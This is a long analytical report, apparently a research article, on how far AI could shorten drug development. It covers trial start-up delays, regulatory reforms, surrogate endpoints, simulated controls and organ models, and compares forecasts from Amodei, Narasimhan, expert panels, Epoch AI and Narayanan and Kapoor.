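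The delays are worse before a drug's first human trial. On average, 380 days pass between a company's request for a first meeting with the FDA and its application to begin human testing. After the agency's 30-day check, ethics reviews and contracts can add up to 13 months before the first patient joins. Companies spend some of the 380 days on necessary laboratory work and some on work the FDA didn't ask for, because they are unsure what it wants and send too much. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by preparing only what an early trial requires.

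Australia handles most early trials by notification. The company sends a form and a fee to the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which does not evaluate any data at that point. TGA's *Clinical trial notification (CTN) scheme* explains that an ethics committee and the institution running the trial must both approve it, but recruitment can begin before the TGA replies. The TGA can still inspect or stop a trial. HHS reports that Australian trials can begin within 70 days of the final plan. Teslo estimates that trials start about twice as fast there as in the United States, though her figure comes from informal interviews.

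Notification suits familiar kinds of drugs best. The more novel or uncertain a product is, the more likely Australia is to require a full review first, according to Mallesons' *Navigating Australia's clinical trial landscape*, a law firm's guide. An AI-designed drug that works in a completely new way might therefore not qualify for notification. But review doesn't guarantee safety. The British regulator had approved the trial of TGN1412, the antibody that caused organ failure in six volunteers.

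American politicians from both parties want to try the Australian system. The FDA (2026) has so far chosen a milder reform, a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. The pilot accepted applications until 30 October 2026, so there are no results yet. The FDA also asked for comments on using AI to choose doses, monitor safety and recruit patients in early trials. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), another law firm's analysis, argues that such tools cannot close the gap with Australia and China, because the delay comes from the approval process.

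### Finding patients

More than 70% of cancer patients are willing to join a trial, but fewer than 5% receive treatment in one, according to a 2024 study that HHS cites. Many live far from a trial site, don't meet strict entry rules or have doctors who lack the time to explain the trial. Companies also hesitate to pay for transport or childcare because American anti-kickback law leaves it unclear what they may offer. In June 2026 the government asked for comments on possible exemptions.

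Simpler trials can recruit much faster. In March 2020, researchers at Oxford set up RECOVERY, a trial of COVID-19 treatments in ordinary British hospitals, and enrolled the first patient nine days after drafting the plan. Staff filled in short forms, a computer assigned the treatment, and the main endpoint was death within 28 days. By mid-June, results from more than 6,000 patients had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among people who needed oxygen. Few trials could match that pace without a pandemic filling hospitals with eligible patients, but much of the simple design would work in other trials.

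AI might also help with recruitment and record-keeping. In August 2026 the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, an academic research group, estimated how much time and money an AI agent would save in developing a cancer drug. The agent, from the software company Medable, reviews trial data, asks hospitals about missing values and drafts emails for the staff who monitor the hospitals. Tufts calculated the savings with a financial model, using its own benchmarks for cancer trials and Medable's figures for the agent's cost and the time it saves. It did not compare trials with and without the agent.

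Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) reports that the agent would save about 10 weeks and up to $5.6 million in late-stage trials. Medable's *New Tufts CSDD Analysis Finds AI Agents Can Deliver* (2026) also gives $5.6 million, from on-site monitoring in a Phase III trial, but reports about 18 weeks saved. The 18-week figure fits the other figures in Medable's announcement, where recruitment ends 109 to 119 days sooner and the data are ready for analysis about two weeks sooner. Neither account explains the difference or names a funder. Medable has a clear interest in the result because it sells the agent, and it also supplied the crucial data.

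Axios warns that people would have to check the agent's work, which could use up some of the time saved. Medable's chief medical officer, Pamela Tenaerts, told PharmaVoice that the model already accounts for human checks, but that nobody has yet modelled diseases other than cancer. Even a saving of 18 weeks is only about 3.5% of the ten years human testing typically takes, or about 7% if the saving applies to Phase II and Phase III separately.

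### How does an early measurement become an endpoint?

A trial can avoid a long wait for outcomes if regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, such as bone density in place of fractures. Under a 2016 law, the FDA set up a process for qualifying new ones. A research team submits a letter of intent, then a plan for gathering evidence, and finally the evidence. If the agency agrees, any company may use the measurement for the stated purpose. Only bone density has completed the process as a surrogate endpoint for large trials. IFP's *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years* explains the delay.

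The academic team behind the effort, called SABRE, started in 2013. Doctors had used bone density since the 1980s and almost every osteoporosis trial had measured it, so SABRE could use existing data instead of running new experiments. The data were scattered among companies that had since merged or sold their drugs, and each transfer required legal negotiations. By 2018 the team had combined the records of more than 150,000 people in about 50 randomised trials.

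SABRE then had to show that drugs which raise bone density more also prevent more fractures. People with dense bones break fewer of them, but that correlation is not enough, just as it was not enough that people with high HDL had fewer heart attacks. To test the effect of drugs, researchers plot each trial as a point, with the increase in density over placebo on the horizontal axis and the reduction in fractures on the vertical axis. The statistic R² measures how closely the points follow a line. An R² of 0.65 means that differences in density account for 65% of the variation in fracture benefit between trials.

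Researchers often treat an R² of 0.65 as the mark of a strong surrogate. At least one bone density measure exceeded it for spinal fractures and for non-spinal fractures, while blood pressure, which regulators have long accepted as a surrogate for stroke, reaches only 0.58. Hip fractures were too rare for such a clear result, but SABRE calculated that a drug that raises hip density by at least 3.18% should significantly reduce them.

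The regulatory process took another seven years. The SABRE team submitted its letter of intent in 2018. The FDA accepted the full plan in 2022 and issued its decision in December 2025, almost a year later than it had announced. The team had about $2 million for the whole project, less than 1% of the cost of one fracture trial. Every osteoporosis company benefits from a qualified endpoint, so none has much reason to pay for it alone.

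AI could have helped SABRE find, clean and combine the data, and one of its leaders thinks extra staff for this work would have sped the project up. But AI could not have made the owners hand over the data. A newly discovered marker would usually take longer because past trials did not measure it, although researchers could sometimes test frozen blood samples from those trials. Still, the process need not take 12 years, since the FDA let one company, Entera Bio, use bone density in its main trial in July 2025, before the formal decision.

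The new endpoint also shortens follow-up by less than some people hoped. IFP expected trials of less than 18 months, but the endpoint the FDA qualified is the change in hip density after 24 months. Fracture trials take two to five years, so the new endpoint saves at most about three years of follow-up, plus the time needed to recruit thousands more patients.

### Analysis and review

After the last patient's visit, the company has to check the data, analyse them and write an application that can exceed 100,000 pages. AI can already do much of the drafting. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the drug maker Novo Nordisk had used Claude to cut the time needed to draft a trial report from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, though people still have to check the draft.

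The FDA can also review a drug quickly when it makes the drug a priority. It authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after the company applied, and in 2025 it started a voucher programme that aims for decisions on selected drugs within one to two months. To review every drug this quickly, the agency would need many more reviewers, or software that the reviewers trusted.

In June 2026 the FDA proposed accepting a single large trial, with supporting evidence, in more cases than before. That would require fewer patients and cost less, but it would often save little time, because companies tend to run their two Phase III trials at the same time.

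AI may also produce some of the evidence in an application. The FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), asks a company to define precisely the question its AI model is meant to answer and to test the model more rigorously when a mistake would do more harm. One example is a model used to decide which trial patients can safely go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. That model needs strong evidence because a mistake could kill a patient and no other test would catch the error.

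### Simulated control patients

Companies want to replace some of the patients in control groups with simulated ones. A program trained on the records of past control patients uses a new patient's age, symptoms and test results to predict how that person would do without the drug.

The safer way to use these predictions keeps a real control group. Statisticians adjust every patient's result, in both groups, for what the program predicted. This removes some of the ordinary variation between patients, so the trial needs fewer of them. If predictions and results have a correlation of ρ, the number falls to

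(1 − ρ²) × the original number

With a correlation of 0.5, the 784-person trial needs 588 people, and recruitment takes 12 months instead of 16. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind, from the company Unlearn, for Phase II and III trials whose outcomes are measured on a continuous scale. A poor program does little harm because patients still enter the two groups at random, so its mistakes affect both groups alike.

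Removing the control group altogether is much riskier. Suppose a program trained on past patients' records predicts that people with a lung disease will lose 200 millilitres of lung capacity a year, but better care has since cut the loss to 120. If a useless drug is tested without real controls, the patients taking it will lose 120 millilitres, and the drug will seem to have prevented a loss of 80.

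Regulators sometimes accept the records of past patients as a comparison group, mainly for rare or deadly diseases with a predictable course. According to Cooley, the FDA's proposals of June 2026 describe more situations in which such comparisons can count. In 2023 Shirley Wang and colleagues tested how well old records can replace a trial by using insurance claims to imitate 32 completed randomised trials. The correlation between their estimates and the trials' results was 0.82 overall, 0.93 for the trials they could imitate closely and 0.53 for the rest.

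### Organ models

An organ chip is a small device in which living human cells grow beside channels of flowing fluid, so they behave more like an organ than cells in a dish do. Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports on a test of Emulate's liver chip with 27 drugs. The chip detected 87% of the drugs known to harm the liver and raised no false alarms. The result is promising, but the test was small. Even if all 27 drugs had been safe and the chip had cleared every one, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 10%.

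Animal tests are expensive as well as imperfect. Developing a typical antibody drug uses 144 monkeys, which can cost up to $50,000 each, or $7.2 million in total. On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026) changed its regulations to make clear that companies may use methods other than animal tests to check safety before human trials, where appropriate. Congress had already passed a law with similar wording in December 2022. The new rule doesn't approve any particular method, and in October the FDA had still not qualified Emulate's chip. Companies that sell drugs worldwide may also still need animal data for regulators in other countries.

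Computer models of organs have done well on narrow questions. In 2017 Elisa Passini and colleagues simulated the effects of 62 drugs on human heart cells and correctly classified the risk of dangerous heart rhythms for 89% of the drugs, compared with up to 75% in animal studies. Since 2008 the FDA has accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps. The agency also lets companies use simulations to set doses for some drug combinations that no trial has tested.

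These models work because scientists understand the process and have measured it many times. They replace animal tests or small supporting studies, but the insulin software still needed human trials. No major regulator accepts a simulation as the main proof that a new drug helps patients.

### How many trials would it take to trust a prediction?

Suppose an AI system predicts whether drugs will succeed in Phase III, and its developers believe it is right 95% of the time. To confirm this to within five percentage points either way, they have to compare its predictions with the results of

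1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² ≈ 73

completed trials. The 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence. The formula is an approximation, and slightly optimistic. If the system got 69 of 73 right, a better method would put its true accuracy between about 87% and 98%. Confirming the 95% to within one point would take about 1,825 trials.

Accuracy in one field is weak evidence of accuracy in another. A system that predicts cancer trials well may be useless for osteoporosis, and one that is accurate for ordinary bone drugs could still be wrong about fluoride, which raises density by changing the mineral itself. At 73 trials per disease, testing a system separately on ten diseases would take 730 trials, and each new type of drug would add more. SABRE spent years gathering all the osteoporosis data it could and got about 50 trials, too few for even one disease.

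AI models have been trained on most published research, so few old results can fairly test their predictions. The cleanest test is to record their predictions for trials now under way and wait for the results, which would take years for diseases that progress slowly.

A high accuracy score can also mean little. Only 28% of drugs pass Phase II, so a program that predicted failure for every drug would be right 72% of the time without ever finding a useful one. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for successes and failures, and measuring both takes still more trials.

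A system could be useful long before it met this standard. A company choosing among 20 candidate drugs needs only a better guess than its chemists can make. A regulator that allowed the system to replace a trial would need far more evidence, because no later trial would catch its mistakes.

### What made the COVID-19 vaccines so fast?

Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines as a model for testing a drug in about a year. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled on a vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. The FDA authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Faster design could have saved at most two days of those 11 months, although the design relied on years of earlier research into related viruses.

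The companies saved time mainly by overlapping steps that usually follow one another. Moderna began human tests while animal studies were still under way. Pfizer and BioNTech started testing several vaccine candidates in people in April, chose one in July and within days began a combined Phase II and III trial. Factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the American government bore much of Moderna's financial risk.

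Pfizer's main COVID-19 vaccine trial enrolled about 43,500 people and Moderna's about 30,400. Neither had to run for long because infections were so common. Within 16 weeks of the start of Pfizer's trial, researchers had counted 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. Fewer than 1% of the placebo group had fallen ill. If the virus had spread a tenth as fast, the same trial might have taken years.

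The vaccine's large effect helped too. Twenty cases, with 19 in the placebo group and one in the vaccine group, would already have been strong evidence that it worked, which is consistent with Amodei's argument. But the FDA wanted two months of follow-up after the last dose for at least half of the participants. Pfizer applied on 20 November, once it had those data, so safety follow-up determined the date more than proof of benefit did. The company also had to show that its factories could make the vaccine consistently. Full approval came in August 2021, after longer follow-up. Even then, the trial had been too small to reveal the heart inflammation that affects roughly one in 10,000 boys aged 16 and 17 after the second dose.

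Most drug trials can't rely on frequent infections, but more companies could overlap the stages of development if AI made success more likely. Suppose preparing a factory and a large trial before the early results are in costs $100 million. A company that did this for every drug would spend $1.5 billion per success if one drug in 15 succeeded, but $200 million if one in two did. Better predictions of which drugs will work could therefore let more companies afford the overlap, which would shorten development even if every trial took as long as before.

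### More early trials

Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* describes how the small early trials she favours could become part of drug design. Researchers would try a drug in a few patients, measure as much as possible, improve the drug and try again. AI models would learn from each round, including the failures, and help design the next version.

Her main example is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take a patient's immune cells, engineer them to recognise a cancer and put them back. The first versions killed cancer cells in a dish but gave patients no lasting benefit. In trials that usually enrolled fewer than ten people, researchers tracked the cells in patients' blood and found that they recognised the cancer but soon disappeared. Immunologists already knew that such cells need a second signal to keep working, which the first designs had left out.

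Carl June's group at the University of Pennsylvania added the second signal and reported in 2011 that the cells multiplied more than a thousandfold in a patient and survived for months. In the trial that led to the first approval, in 2017, 82% of the young leukaemia patients treated went into complete remission.

A cleverer designer might have included the second signal from the start, since the knowledge was already available, which supports the view that AI could skip some rounds. But the small trials showed which of several possible faults mattered, and the strength of the improved cells surprised even June's group. CAR-T is also an example chosen in hindsight because it succeeded, while many other therapies went through repeated small trials and never worked.

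Critics worry that easier trials would expose more patients to bad drugs. Teslo replies that researchers also use trial results to make the next drugs better. That is a good reason to run informative trials, though early volunteers still take risks that benefit later patients. Teslo also wants cheaper manufacturing for small studies. American researchers often have to meet the standards for mass-produced medicines, which can cost millions of dollars for a handful of patients, while Australia allows more flexible methods under strict oversight.

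The number of trial rounds that fit in a decade depends heavily on start-up time. If each small trial lasts six months and takes 13 months to start, six rounds fit. If each takes 70 days to start, 14 fit, not counting the time to redesign the drug. AI could help researchers learn more from each round, but only if it has access to the results. If companies keep their data as scattered as the osteoporosis records were, each company's AI will learn mainly from that company's own patients.

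## How large a speed-up do forecasters expect, and why do they disagree?

Dario Amodei expects AI to fit a century of medical progress into about ten years. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, expects AI to cut the time it takes to develop a drug by a third over the same period. The forecasts differ partly because Narasimhan's is about latency, the time one drug takes from start to finish, while Amodei's is mostly about throughput, or how much all projects together achieve each year.

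### One drug or many

Suppose a drug needs 12 years: four before human trials, seven in trials and one in regulatory review. That is fairly quick, since OpenAI estimates 12 to 15 years for the whole path, with a median of 8.3 years in clinical development.

| Change | Before trials | In trials | Review | Total years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 | 1 | 12 | None |
| Instant design | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 1.5 times |
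| Trials take half as long | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 8.5 | 1.4 times |
| Both | 0 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.7 times |

"Instant design" is a generous assumption here, because it also makes the animal tests instant. A tenfold speed-up for a single drug would require the whole programme to fit into just over 14 months. If the FDA took two of those months for its review, about a year would remain for all three phases of trials. The trials would therefore have to be about as short as the one-year trials that Patel and Amodei discussed.

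Throughput could rise much further. If AI supplied ten times as many candidates and tripled the share that succeed, the FDA would approve 30 times as many drugs, or about 1,500 a year instead of 50. But the extra approvals wouldn't begin until the first of the new candidates finished their trials. The next table shows total approvals over the first ten years, assuming 50 a year until those trials finish and 1,500 a year afterwards.

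| Time to develop one drug | Approvals in ten years | Equivalent at today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 500 | 10 years |
| 8 years | 3,400 | 68 years |
| 4.5 years | About 8,500 | 170 years |

The same thirtyfold rise in throughput could thus bring well over a century's worth of approvals in a decade, or no extra approvals at all. A forecast with a deadline depends on latency even when it is about the total amount of progress. (Counting approvals is also crude, since a cure for pancreatic cancer counts the same as a fifth pill for psoriasis.)

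Trials may run out of patients first. At Norstella's pass rates, 50 approvals a year require about 100 drugs to enter Phase III. Even if none failed, 1,500 approvals would require 1,500 drugs. At 1,000 patients per drug, trials would need at least 1.5 million volunteers a year, compared with about 100,000 for 50 approvals. The drug industry expects far less growth than this in the near term. Axios reports that the TD Cowen survey pointed to growth of more than 10% in new development programmes over three to five years.

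Shorter trials would help here too, because each one would free hospital staff and money for the next.

### What drug companies expect

Narasimhan gave his forecast in a *Financial Times* interview published on 23 November 2026. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀* (2026) relays the main figures. Novartis hopes to cut the average time from the start of research to approval from 12 years to eight within a decade. AI could save up to two of the four years before human trials, so at least two more years would have to come from trials and review. Narasimhan also hopes that 12% of drugs entering human trials will reach the market, compared with an industry average of 8% now.

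If Novartis kept the same number of drugs in development at any one time, an average development time of eight years would let it start about 1.5 times as many each year. Combined with the better success rate, even this cautious forecast implies roughly 2.25 times as many approvals a year, once the new programmes have had time to finish.

He had been more hopeful at an earlier Anthropic event. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that he spoke of seven or eight years and of doubling the success rate to 16%. He divided development time into information latency, operational latency and biological latency (animal tests, cell models and human trials). AI could sharply cut the first two, which make up roughly 40% of the total, but would do little to shorten the third.

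Forty per cent of 12 years is 4.8 years, so 7.2 years would remain if AI removed every delay that isn't biological. Narasimhan's forecast of eight years is cautious about biology, but it is quite demanding about everything else, because AI would have to remove four of those 4.8 years, or five-sixths of the non-biological delay.

He is cautious because he thinks biologists understand perhaps 5% of what happens in the human body. The Israeli journalist קאהאן (2026), in *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות*, quotes him as adding that people understand far more about code and language, which makes them easier for AI to learn and predict. The 5% can only be a guess, since nobody knows how much remains to be discovered. But his wider point fits the record so far, as AI has done much better in mathematics than in Phase II trials.

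Narasimhan expects the truth to lie somewhere between the AI companies' hopes and the drug industry's scepticism, according to the fullest account of the interview, a Chinese wire story (赵, 2026, *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期*). He says that if researchers could convince regulators that they can predict how a drug will behave in people, regulators might relax their requirements, and AI could then speed up development a great deal. He disagrees with the AI companies about how long it will take to learn enough about the body.

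He has sat on Anthropic's board since April 2026, so he has a reason to promote AI. But he also has a reason to play it down, because he runs a company whose experience with long, expensive trials protects it from newcomers.

Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, is blunter. He called the technology industry's projections "complete BS", according to Shrivastav in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*. He said Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms that were asked to analyse 10,000 compounds, and that none had independently produced a viable drug. That is a reason to distrust those firms' sales pitches, but it does not show what the models of late 2026 could do. Leiden may also be biased, because Vertex would have to compete with any AI company that succeeded.

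Shrivastav contrasts him with Demis Hassabis of Isomorphic Labs, who has argued that AI could cut drug discovery from a decade to a few weeks and has spoken of an "end of disease" within the next ten years. In the worked example, discovery and preclinical tests take four of the 12 years, so cutting discovery to a few weeks would still leave about eight years.

### "Relics of the past"

Amodei made his boldest forecast in a video for investors, which Anthropic released on 10 November 2026 while it was selling shares. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible, and that doctors and a biotechnology executive also objected.

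This goes further than Amodei's 2024 essay, where the 5 to 10 years began only once AI had become extremely capable. The decade, counted from the video, ends in November 2036. If a drug still needs eight years after its design, a cure would have to enter human trials by late 2028 to win approval in time. If trials took half as long, it could enter them as late as spring 2032. Doctors would then have to treat most of the world's patients within months of approval for the diseases to become relics.

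Amodei's argument about very effective drugs may make the claim plausible for some cancers, but hardly for Alzheimer's. Alzheimer's develops over many years before symptoms appear, so a prevention trial would probably have to begin soon and last most of the decade.

### What panels of experts expect

Surveys draw on people with less at stake. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

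The tenth round, in June and July 2026, asked about health. The panel had to suppose that AI progress up to 2030 would be either slow or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives these median forecasts from the experts:

| Outcome | Recent figure | After slow AI progress | After rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
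| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million a year | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

Americans gained about 13 years of life expectancy between 1946 and 2023. If AI progress is rapid, the experts expect a gain of 16 years over the next 77, which is only about a quarter faster. They gave this modest forecast even though the panel's original description of rapid progress had AI developing new cures for cancer by itself by 2030. Amodei's 2024 essay, by contrast, suggested that the human lifespan might double to about 150 within his compressed century.

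But life expectancy is hard to raise. Preventing every death from cancer would add only about three years in the United States, because many of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else. The ten-year gap between the slow and rapid forecasts is therefore as large as the gain from several such cures.

The panel was also cautious about economic growth. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and sees a one-in-ten chance that they grow by at least 10%. A century of technological progress in a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse define it, would require productivity to grow by about 13% a year. Most of the panel evidently does not expect progress that fast, even with very capable AI.

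In an earlier round, held in August and September 2025, 277 experts forecast what share of the sales of recently approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports their median forecasts as 1.6% for 2027, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040. The superforecasters expected 45% for 2040, and the public expected 15%.

Those numbers describe how widely companies will use AI, not how much faster they will work. Even if every drug company used AI to design every molecule by 2040, each drug might still take 12 years to develop. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as "AI-discovered", and several of the higher forecasts relied on a broad definition. The 2027 figure may depend largely on one drug, zasocitinib, and on whether people accept it as an AI drug.

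### How good are the experts' forecasts?

The same survey has already had one striking failure, on the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The experts put it at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Sceptics on the panel argued that these problems need deep new concepts that the current kind of AI could not supply. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

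One surprise proves little, because events that careful forecasters rate at 10% should happen one time in ten. But LEAP's experts also underestimated AI on software tasks. In a survey that closed on 11 May 2026, their median forecast was that AI would manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports both figures.

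Both cases concern work on computers, where results are quick to check. They are good reasons to expect more from AI's thinking than the panel did, but only weak reasons to expect shorter trials. There is no comparable test of the panel's medical forecasts yet, because most of them are for dates decades away.

The panel became more optimistic between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Experts who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Superforecasters moved from 7.50 to 7.89, though most respondents hardly changed their answers.

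Part of the distance between the panel and Amodei is about when very capable AI will arrive. The spring survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that beats nearly all professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Provided it arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Someone who expects such AI in 2050 can accept all of Amodei's reasoning about biology and still reject his dates. (The panel gave these answers before most of the year's mathematical results, which might have brought some of the dates forward.)

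Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who describe the panel's first three rounds, find that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Reporting only the median leaves out both. For example, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least 50% of sales in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less.

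*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists further weaknesses of expert surveys: the wording of a question can sway the answers, the people who agree to take part may be unrepresentative, and any number in the question can pull forecasts towards it. LEAP asks the same people repeatedly, which helps show who changes their mind for good reasons but does not solve these problems.

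### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In September 2025, Epoch AI published *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. Epoch AI extended existing trends, assuming that companies would keep building larger data centres and training larger models. It then considered what AI could do for scientists if it kept improving on current tests.

Its staff expected AI in 2030 to write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn rough ideas into formal proofs and answer difficult questions about laboratory methods. They thought this might make other scientists perhaps 10–20% more productive, which was about how much they believed coding assistants were helping programmers. They expected far less change in approved medicines by 2030, because trials take years.

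The mathematical part of this forecast was out of date by the end of 2026, when AI was finding and formalising major proofs. The medical part has held up better. A drug designed in September 2025 would have little more than five years to win approval by the end of 2030.

Epoch AI's forecast of 10–20% is also about desk work, so it can't be compared directly with Amodei's tenfold speed-up. The forecast stops at 2030, before the end of the decade that most concerns Amodei.

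### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the main effects of AI to take decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread as electricity and the internet did, at a pace that depends on people and organisations. They regard those as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, each of which has its own speed limit. A laboratory can invent a better model in months, but a hospital has to find out where the model fails, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They expect adoption to remain slow in dangerous settings, and they think it should.

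One of their examples is a program that the American company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but independent researchers found in 2021 that it missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes flagged sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

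In a later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to science. They write that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, without a comparable rise in progress. They compare producing more papers to adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the queue. If AI mainly helps scientists write more papers, it might even slow progress by burying the good ideas.

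The essays explain persuasively why better AI does not immediately produce better medicine, but they are less useful for forecasting because they don't estimate how much faster a drug might reach patients. Mathematics also shows that a field can change within months when results are easy to check and mistakes harm nobody, although Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between safe and dangerous settings allows for that. Narayanan and Kapoor have less commercial interest in the answer than the head of an AI company, but they sell a sceptical book about AI.

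### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | What the forecast measures | Size and period | Main assumption | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (2024 essay) | Progress in biology and medicine | 50–100 years' worth in 5–10 years | Millions of copies of AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners | Runs an AI company |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Average progress across technologies | A century's worth in a decade | Thinking can largely make up for scarce experiments | No product to sell |
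| Jones | Speed of progress towards one research goal | Ceiling of 2.25 times with today's division of work, 225 times if AI takes over 90% of human tasks; no date | Slow tasks hold back the rest strongly (θ = −1) | None obvious |
| Narasimhan | Average time to develop a drug | From 12 years to 8 by about 2036 | Animal and human tests remain necessary | Runs a drug company and sits on Anthropic's board |
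| LEAP experts | US life expectancy | 95 instead of 85 in 2100 | Rapid instead of slow AI progress by 2030 | Some work for AI companies |
| Epoch AI | Scientists' productivity at desk work | Perhaps 10–20% by 2030 | AI keeps improving along existing trends | Google DeepMind commissioned the forecast |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Effects of AI on the economy and society | Decades; no figure | Organisations adapt slowly | Sell a sceptical book |

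Several of these forecasts could be right together. AI could make scientists 20% more productive at their desks by 2030, then cut drug development to eight years by 2036, while Jones's ceilings stayed in place. But Narasimhan's forecast conflicts with Amodei's promise to investors. If the average drug approved in 2036 took eight years to develop, companies would have started work on it in about 2028, using the AI available then.

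### Where the forecasters disagree

The expected speed-up depends heavily on the share of research that needs only a computer. If Narasimhan is right that 40% of drug development is delay of a kind AI can remove, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 1.67 times, compared with ten times for a share of 90%. Two forecasters who agree about how capable AI will be in 2030 could therefore still give forecasts that differ by a factor of six.

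Optimists would answer that the share is not fixed, because researchers can redesign their methods around plentiful AI reasoning. The history of electric power gives some support to both sides. Early factories replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. They became much more productive only after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, which took about 40 years. Software research may change within weeks, as Forethought expects, but drug trials seem more likely to change slowly, as factories did. AI might help with the redesign, though, which electric motors could not do.

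Forecasters also disagree about how predictable biology is. OpenAI points out that drug development has become roughly 80 times less productive since 1950, despite an 800-fold improvement in one method of making compounds and a billion-fold improvement in reading DNA. Sceptics can reasonably take this as a warning about any new tool, although stricter safety rules and competition from good older drugs explain some of the decline, and neither of those earlier tools could choose a target or plan a trial. An AI that could predict which targets matter would improve the step where most drugs now fail, but trial results so far show little sign of this.

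The COVID-19 vaccines showed that institutions can move quickly when they have to, and the American reforms of 2026 suggest that officials want to shorten ordinary trials too. But approving a treatment does not ensure that patients benefit from it. Doctors have been able to cure most tuberculosis since the 1950s, yet it still killed more than a million people in 2023. Many LEAP forecasters therefore doubted that new AI-discovered treatments would soon do much about such diseases, whose persistence they blamed on poverty and weak health systems. Some thought AI might reduce deaths mainly by making poor countries richer, which would take longer than introducing a new drug and would not be affected by trial reform.

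Finally, the forecasters define success differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an average, which could reach a century of progress by 2036 even if Alzheimer's were still incurable. Amodei named particular diseases to investors, including cancer, which is hundreds of different diseases.
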